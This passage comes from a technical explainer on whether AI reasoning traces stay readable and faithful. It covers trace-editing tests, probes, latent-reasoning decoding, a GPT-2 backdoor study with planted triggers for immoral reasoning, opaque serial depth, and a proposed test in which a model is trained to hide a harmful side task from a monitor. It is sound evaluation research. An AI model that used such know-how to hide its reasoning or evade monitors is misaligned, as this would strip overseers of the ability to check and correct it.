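Hiding the trace from graders doesn't stop drift, because the same outcome reward still acts on the trace. Some pressure on the trace's appearance also remains. Korbak and colleagues explain that the same network writes the trace and the answer, so training the answer to look good can change how the trace reads. Graders can also gain access to the trace by accident. In some training runs for recent OpenAI models, language models that helped set the reward could read the traces, according to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The review mostly agrees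 with OpenAI's analysis of the consequences.

If none of this keeps the traces readable, a developer can go back to an earlier version of the model, as Korbak and colleagues suggest, but loses whatever the model has learned since. This requires measuring readability regularly during training. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes evaluating monitorability both during training and before deployment. The Frontier Model Forum says a developer might also reject a change that makes a model slightly more capable but its traces much less legible.

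Such decisions need an estimate of how much accuracy is lost for a given gain in legibility, which Theorem 3 can't provide. A developer could get one by repeating the same reinforcement learning with a remedy at several strengths, for example with a fixed reference model and different values of β, and plotting accuracy against how well outside readers follow the traces. The tasks would have to be new to the model, since there was almost no drift to prevent on Qwen's version of GSM8K.

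## Checking that the steps can be read and are really used

A trace can be clear to readers and still have little effect on the answer. The model might work out the answer in its hidden states and write a plausible solution alongside it. An evaluator can check for this by altering the trace and seeing whether the answer changes. These tests come first because they need only the text, while finding out when the model reached its answer requires access to its hidden states.

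### Altering a trace

Before altering anything, the evaluator should measure the model's accuracy with its own full trace and with no trace. If the two are equal, the model doesn't need the steps for this task, and the other tests will reveal little. Models sample their words at random, so the evaluator should repeat each test many times.

The simplest test is to cut the trace short. In the car problem, the prose trace defines the distance d, gives the two driving times, sets up the equation, and then works out that 3.5 hours of driving remain. The evaluator stops the trace after each of these sentences and makes the model answer immediately. The model passes if it is rarely right after the first sentence and becomes more reliable with each sentence. It fails if it answers 120 just as often after the first sentence as after the last. Sullivan and Koller also cut traces short, but they tested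 legibility by having other models answer instead of the model that wrote the trace.

Next, the evaluator changes one step. In the car problem, the drive back takes d/80 hours. The evaluator changes 80 to 40 there and in the equation, deletes everything after the equation, and lets the model continue from

d/60 + 0.5 + d/40 = 4

Since 1/60 + 1/40 = 1/24, this gives d = 84.

| What the model writes next | What it suggests |
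|---|---|
| 84 | The model calculated its answer from the altered step |
| A remark that the return speed is 80, then 120 | The model read the altered step and corrected it |
| 120 without comment | Several explanations are possible |
| Some other number | The change confused the model, which says little about how it normally uses the step |

The third test is to reword the trace without changing its meaning, for example by replacing "the drive out takes d/60 hours" with "going there takes d/60 hours". The model passes if its accuracy stays the same. A drop suggests that the exact words carried information beyond their ordinary meaning. This test misses some private codes. For example, a model that added 10 to every number it wrote would pass, because rewording leaves the numbers unchanged.

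In the fourth test, the evaluator replaces the whole trace with the same number of dots. If the model uses the content of its steps, accuracy should fall to about the level without a trace. If accuracy stays high, the model needed only the extra positions. He and colleagues ran this test on four open-weight models, and all four clearly passed.

All four tests check whether the trace affects the answer, but they can't show whether the trace leaves out something else that affects the answer. To test for such omissions, researchers plant a hint in the question, such as a remark that a teacher got 105. If the model switches its answer to 105 because of the hint, a faithful trace should mention the teacher. Kudo, Aoki and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Faithfully and Iteratively Compute Answers During CoT*, describe two earlier studies that defined faithfulness this way.

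### Why the answer may stay at 120

If the model still answers 120 after the evaluator changes the return speed in the trace to 40 km/h, it may not have used the trace. It may have solved the problem directly from the question, since current models can do many short tasks without written steps, or it may have memorized the answer during training. But it may also have used the rest of the trace and corrected the speed without writing the correction, since the question still gives the return speed as 80. If the evaluator missed a sentence when editing, the model could also have copied the right speed from there.

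Further changes help to separate these explanations:

- **Change the speed in the question too.** A model that remembers the answer will still write 120, while one that calculates should write 84.
- **Change a number that the question doesn't give.** If the trace says that 2.8 hours of driving remain instead of 3.5, the distance should come out as 96 km. The model can't copy 3.5 from the question, although it could do the subtraction again.
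- **Use a longer problem.** If the model almost never solves the problem without a trace, it probably can't get the right answer by ignoring the trace.

Models often give the same answer after their intermediate steps are altered. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier studies found models surprisingly robust to inserted mistakes and changed symbols. That robustness is useful in a system that has to recover from its own errors, so an unchanged answer isn't a failure on its own.

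### Answers computed while the trace is written

To find out when a model settles on an answer, researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts some value from the model's hidden states. If a probe can predict the final answer before the trace begins, the model may not need the trace to find it.

Kudo and colleagues used problems such as "A = 1 + B, B = 2 + 3, A = ?", in which every value is a single digit. The models received three worked examples and then wrote traces in the same format, restating each equation, filling in the known values and giving the result. Kudo and colleagues trained a separate probe for every position, layer and variable on 10,000 problems and tested it on 2,000 others that shared no sums with the training set.

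Before Qwen2.5-7B began its trace, the best probe for A, the final answer, was right only 18% of the time, and the best probe for B, which takes one addition, was right about 50% of the time. During the trace, both accuracies rose to 97% or more, usually a few tokens before the value appeared in the text. Eight other models showed the same pattern. When a problem included a variable that the answer didn't depend on, no probe predicted its value correctly more than 44% of the time, so the model apparently didn't calculate it in the same way.

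A probe shows that a hidden state contains information, but not that the model uses it. Kudo and colleagues therefore also replaced hidden states with those from a different problem, a technique called activation patching. Replacing states in the trace often changed the final answer to the other problem's answer, while replacing states in the question had little effect. Most of the states that affected the answer were in the last equation that gave a needed value. So if an evaluator changes 80 to 40 in an early sentence of the car problem but not in the equation, the answer may stay the same even if the model relies on its trace.

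Kudo and colleagues conclude that the traces faithfully reflect the computation, but they limit this conclusion to their artificial arithmetic problems, where the examples also dictated the form of the trace. The result shows that the models used the written steps, but real traces could still leave out other influences on the answer.

### Answers fixed before the trace reveals them

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found a different pattern on easier questions. They studied the large reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on two multiple-choice tests. MMLU-Redux is a corrected version of MMLU and mostly requires recall, and GPQA-Diamond has 198 graduate-level science questions.

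Boppana and colleagues estimated the model's answer at successive points in each trace in three ways. They applied a probe to the hidden states up to that point, forced the model to answer immediately, and had a second language model, the monitor, infer the answer from the text so far. The monitor could respond that the trace had not yet indicated an answer. On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answers were accurate almost from the start, long before the monitor could identify which option the trace favoured. Boppana and colleagues call such reasoning performative.

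Their measure of performativity compares how quickly the probe's accuracy and the monitor's accuracy rise over the trace:

| Model | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near zero means that the two rise at the same rate, even if the probe stays ahead of the monitor by a constant amount. On the harder questions, DeepSeek-R1's text revealed its answer about as fast as its hidden states did, while gpt-oss-120b's text lagged somewhat behind its hidden states.

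A trace can have a high value without being false, because the model may have a likely answer from the start and then spend a paragraph checking it, while the monitor gives no answer until the text points to one. Even then, the text fails to show how confident the model already is. Stopping as soon as the probe was confident saved up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux, the easier test, and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, with similar accuracy. Much of the text on MMLU-Redux therefore contributed little to the answers.

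Some of the text did reflect real changes. The model backtracked or announced a sudden realisation almost only in responses where the probe also showed a large shift in the predicted answer. The evidence was inconsistent on whether these passages and the shifts happened at the same moment.

The two studies disagree less than their titles suggest. Kudo and colleagues chose problems that need several operations in sequence, and most MMLU questions don't. The probes also differed. In Boppana and colleagues' experiments, probes that read a single position performed near chance, and only probes that combined many positions could predict the answer. Kudo and colleagues' probes read single positions, so their failure to predict the answer before the trace began is weak evidence that it wasn't there. Activation patching is stronger evidence for that conclusion.

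The title of *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) states a broader objection. A model can use every step it writes and still do other work that it doesn't write down, so neither Kudo and colleagues' results nor DeepSeek-R1's low score on GPQA-Diamond rules this objection out.

### Which parts of a trace help

A trace can affect the answer as a whole while many of its sentences do nothing. Bachmann and colleagues, a team at Apple, measured each part's contribution. They define the potential of an unfinished trace as the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from there:

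pot(c_<t; x) = P(y = y* | x, c_<t)

Here x is the question, c_<t is the trace up to token t, and y* is the correct answer. They estimated it by having the model finish the trace 128 times from the same point. Du and colleagues similarly reran a model from different points in its geometry solution.

Bachmann and colleagues prove that the potential, averaged over correct traces, can't fall from one token to the next. Individual traces were much less regular. The table gives the share of correct solutions to AIME 2024 problems that showed each pattern, excluding problems the model always solved. The two Qwen3 models are reasoning models.

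| Model | Steady progress | Sharp rise | Sharp drop | Rise only at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 42% | 62% | 9.5% | 14% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 17% | 37% | 40% | 5% |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 15% | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 36% | 18% | 0% |

Some sharp rises are easy to understand. In one solution by Qwen2.5-7B, the potential rose when the model wrote that the problem was symmetric in x and y. Other sharp rises followed trivial calculations, for no obvious reason. Sharp drops often came from approaches that looked promising but did not lead to a solution.

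When the chance of success rose only at the end, the answer was usually a guess. The model wrote a long attempt with almost no chance of success and then gave the right answer, sometimes writing that the reasoning didn't support it. An evaluator who checks only final answers would count such a trace as successful reasoning.

Flat stretches are harder to interpret. If a model always gets a long multiplication right, writing it out doesn't raise the potential, but the model may still need the result. Bachmann and colleagues point out this limitation. The measure finds the steps where attempts tend to go wrong, which aren't always the steps that the answer depends on.

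Given as little as 20% of a stronger model's trace, weaker models could solve problems they had previously failed, even when the models came from different companies. A private code would be unlikely to help an unrelated model, so the useful content in these traces must have been largely in ordinary language and mathematics.

### Decoding the steps of Coconut and CODI

Continuous steps contain no text to cut or reword, but an evaluator can still remove vectors, replace them, or try to translate them. Dilgren and Wiegreffe (2026), in *Are Latent Reasoning Models Easily Interpretable?*, did this with Coconut and a related method called CODI. CODI trains one network to solve problems both in writing and in vectors, and pushes the hidden state just before the answer to be similar in both cases. Dilgren and Wiegreffe trained versions based on GPT-2 and on a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, each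 with six vectors per problem.

Dilgren and Wiegreffe first checked whether the models needed their vectors. On the ProntoQA and ProsQA logic puzzles, the models nearly always gave the same answer with no vectors as with all six. Models that reasoned in writing needed 47% to 98% of their steps on the three datasets tested. Dilgren and Wiegreffe also trained single models that could answer directly, after reasoning in writing, or after reasoning in vectors. Coconut then did equally well with and without vectors on both sets of puzzles, and CODI's results differed by at most 0.4 points. Coconut's earlier advantage over direct answers on ProsQA, which had seemed to show that vectors can explore several paths at once, therefore probably came from training on worked solutions.

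The vectors did matter on grade-school mathematics, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe tried to read them there. They compared each vector with the model's vocabulary and listed the ten closest tokens. In one problem, Carmen solves 3 crosswords at 10 minutes each and 8 sudokus at 5 minutes each. The lists for successive vectors contained 30, 40 and 70, which are the results of the three steps in the written solution.

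For correct answers, a search of these lists found a complete known solution 65% to 93% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 24% to 36% for incorrect answers. It found solutions to unrelated problems only 2% to 8% of the time, even with five to choose from. However, the search could also take numbers from the question in these tests. When every number had to come from the vectors, the success rate for correct answers was still 65% for Coconut with GPT-2, but only 8% to 17% for the other three models. Those models mostly encoded the results of steps without the numbers that went into them.

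Someone monitoring a real system doesn't have a known solution to look for, so Dilgren and Wiegreffe also built candidate steps from the decoded numbers and tested each by changing the question. For example, if a vector in the car problem encoded the 3.5 hours of driving, it should encode 4.5 when the total time changes from 4 hours to 5. For Coconut with GPT-2, they found a complete trace for 93% of correct answers when each step had to pass at least one of three such tests, and for 67% when each had to pass all three. The rate was up to 62 points lower for incorrect answers. For correct answers from Coconut with the Llama model, the rate was up to 49 points lower than with GPT-2, which puts it below half in at least one setting.

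Coconut and CODI were trained on written solutions, which may be why their vectors resemble those solutions. Dilgren and Wiegreffe warn that the same methods may fail on models whose training ties the vectors less closely to language. Decoding also works worst when the model's answer is wrong, which is when an explanation would be most useful, although a failure to decode could itself be a warning.

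### Longer calculations

The Carmen problem takes three steps. Liang and Pan (2026), in *Do Latent-CoT Models Think Step-by-Step?*, tested CODI on longer calculations with a three-layer network. Each step multiplies the current value by a new number, adds 1, and keeps the remainder after division by 50:

s_t = (s_{t−1} × x_t + 1) mod 50

With two or three steps, all the intermediate values appeared in the vectors. In the two-step case, activation patching confirmed that the network used them. With four or more steps, usually only the last one or two intermediate values were readable, and the network took the final input directly from the question.

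The network could skip early steps because the arithmetic often makes them unimportant. If the new number is 10, for instance, the product modulo 50 depends only on the remainder when the current value is divided by 5. The fifty possible values give only five different products, so most of the earlier history no longer matters. With a prime modulus such as 53, multiplying by 10 keeps all the values distinct. When Liang and Pan used prime moduli, accuracy fell and the readable intermediate values largely disappeared.

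These results suggest that CODI learned a shortcut where one was available and often failed otherwise. The experiment used a three-layer network trained on one type of arithmetic, so it is weak evidence of what a large model would do, but it does show that readable steps on short problems don't guarantee readable steps on long ones.

### Detecting bad reasoning without reading it

A monitor might not need to translate vectors if a probe can detect that something is wrong. Ramjee (2026), in *Ulterior Motives*, trained GPT-2 to reason in vectors about 10,000 social situations and built in two trigger tokens. The first was meant to start immoral reasoning while the model's final action stayed moral. The second triggered the immoral action, but only when the first was also present. With both triggers, 88% of the actions were immoral. With either one alone, at least 91% were moral.

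Ramjee trained probes to distinguish prompts with both triggers from prompts with only the second. He then tested them on prompts with only the first trigger and prompts with neither, where the actions looked almost the same. The probe for the first vector was right 89.4% of the time. Accuracy fell with each later vector, to 58.3% for the sixth, compared with 50% for guessing. Ramjee takes this as evidence that harmful plans form early and then fade as the model settles on a moral action.

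A simpler explanation could be that the probe learned to detect a remnant of the first trigger token in the vectors, and that this remnant faded with distance. In both training and testing, the two groups differed in whether that trigger was present. A control with another token that had no effect on behaviour would help to show whether the probe detects immoral reasoning. Ramjee also notes that harmful reasoning may look different when it arises without a planted trigger, and that larger models may represent it less obviously.

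### How much reasoning an architecture can hide

Tests like these need an existing model, but a developer can calculate opaque serial depth from a system's design. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) proposes this quantity, which is the length of the longest chain of operations that the system can perform without passing through a readable step.

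They count depth as in the circuits discussed earlier, except that each gate works on real numbers. A gate can combine two numbers, such as by adding or multiplying them, or apply a simple function to one. Take a network with one input, two hidden layers of four units each, and one output. The first layer multiplies and then applies a function, which takes 2 operations in sequence. Each unit in the second layer multiplies, adds four numbers in pairs and applies a function, which takes 1 + 2 + 1 = 4. The output multiplies and adds, which takes 1 + 2 = 3. The total of 9 is only an upper bound, because depth is defined as the smallest depth of any reasonably sized circuit that computes the same function.

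For Google's Gemma 3 model with 1 billion parameters, the bound is

4,370 + 8 log₂ T

where T is the number of tokens in the text. Doubling the length of the text adds only 8. At the maximum length, the bound is 4,490, compared with 11,662 for the 27-billion-parameter version. A longer written trace gives the model many more operations in total, but it hardly changes how many can occur between one readable token and the next.

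The result depends on what counts as readable. In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) propose a rule that developers can apply before training. Under the version on the website of Redwood Research, where they work, a step counts as readable if the model learned to produce such outputs from human text or similar material, and nobody has since added new kinds of output or changed how the model interprets them.

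| What passes from one step to the next | Opaque serial depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text | One pass through the network |
| Text that became garbled during reinforcement learning | One pass |
| Coconut's vectors | One pass times the number of vectors |
| The learned symbols of Abstract Chain-of-Thought | One pass times the number of symbols |

Making steps discrete therefore reduces this depth only if the symbols come from a language people already use. The rule also treats garbled text as readable, because nobody can predict before training whether the text will become garbled. For this reason, Sheffield and colleagues present the measure as a complement to direct tests of monitorability.

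Redwood Research gives a rough formula for an ordinary transformer, with logarithms rounded up:

depth ≈ layers × (4 log₂ D + log₂ T + 17)

where D is the number of entries in a hidden state. With 60 layers, 8,192 entries and 131,072 tokens, the depth is 60 × (52 + 17 + 17) = 5,160. If the same network fed back 1,000 vectors before answering, it would be about 5.2 million. No open-weight model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000 by this count. (Its gates differ from those of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, so the two sets of figures aren't comparable.)

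A large depth permits long hidden reasoning but doesn't show that any takes place. Dilgren and Wiegreffe's models could have used six passes on the logic puzzles but didn't need them all. A small depth doesn't guarantee that the text reveals a model's reasoning, either. DeepSeek-R1 is a transformer that reasons in text, yet it reached many MMLU answers long before its trace revealed them. The measure can also mislead for unusual designs. Redwood Research considers the high figure for DeepSeek-V4-Pro a flaw in its definition, because the figure comes from long chains of operations that do very little computation.

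Decoding could change which reasoning steps count as readable. Brown-Cohen and colleagues assume that Coconut's vectors aren't interpretable but leave the question open. Redwood Research doubts that reading hidden states can fully replace written reasoning and expects it to work less well as models grow. The evidence from Coconut and CODI comes from models of about 1 billion parameters or fewer, so it can't settle how well this works in larger models.

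### What developers disclose

Outsiders can calculate the depth of an open-weight model, but not of a model whose design is secret. In *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026), Redwood Research proposes that AI companies report roughly how depth is distributed across their near-frontier models, including internal prototypes. Near-frontier models are general-purpose models at least as capable as the best public models of six months earlier. An outside evaluator would verify the figures, and could do so by interviewing employees, without seeing the design.

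Under the proposal, companies would also share evidence about monitorability, for instance every six months, and let outside experts run their own experiments. In one suggested test, a model does an ordinary job while secretly pursuing a harmful side task, and a monitor reads its trace. The evaluators first tell the model to avoid being caught, then improve the prompt, and finally train the model to hide the side task. The more effort they need before the model evades the monitor, the more monitorable the model is. Companies would also publish a policy on how they weigh performance against monitorability when they choose an architecture.

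A company could instead compare how much a new design improves the model's answers without written reasoning with how much it improves the model overall. A disproportionately large gain without written reasoning would be a warning sign. The company wouldn't have to reveal the architecture, but it would have to train the model carefully to answer directly.

Redwood Research, citing the system card OpenAI published on 3 September 2026, reports that the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's newest model, is substantially less monitorable than those of OpenAI's earlier models. OpenAI had previously reported that reinforcement learning at current scales did not meaningfully harm oversight through reasoning traces. Redwood Research says the cause of the decline is unclear, but that public evidence is consistent with a deeper architecture being a significant part of it. A change in training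 could also lower monitorability, even at the same depth. Verified depth figures for Astra and its predecessor would help separate these explanations, because similar figures would rule out greater depth.
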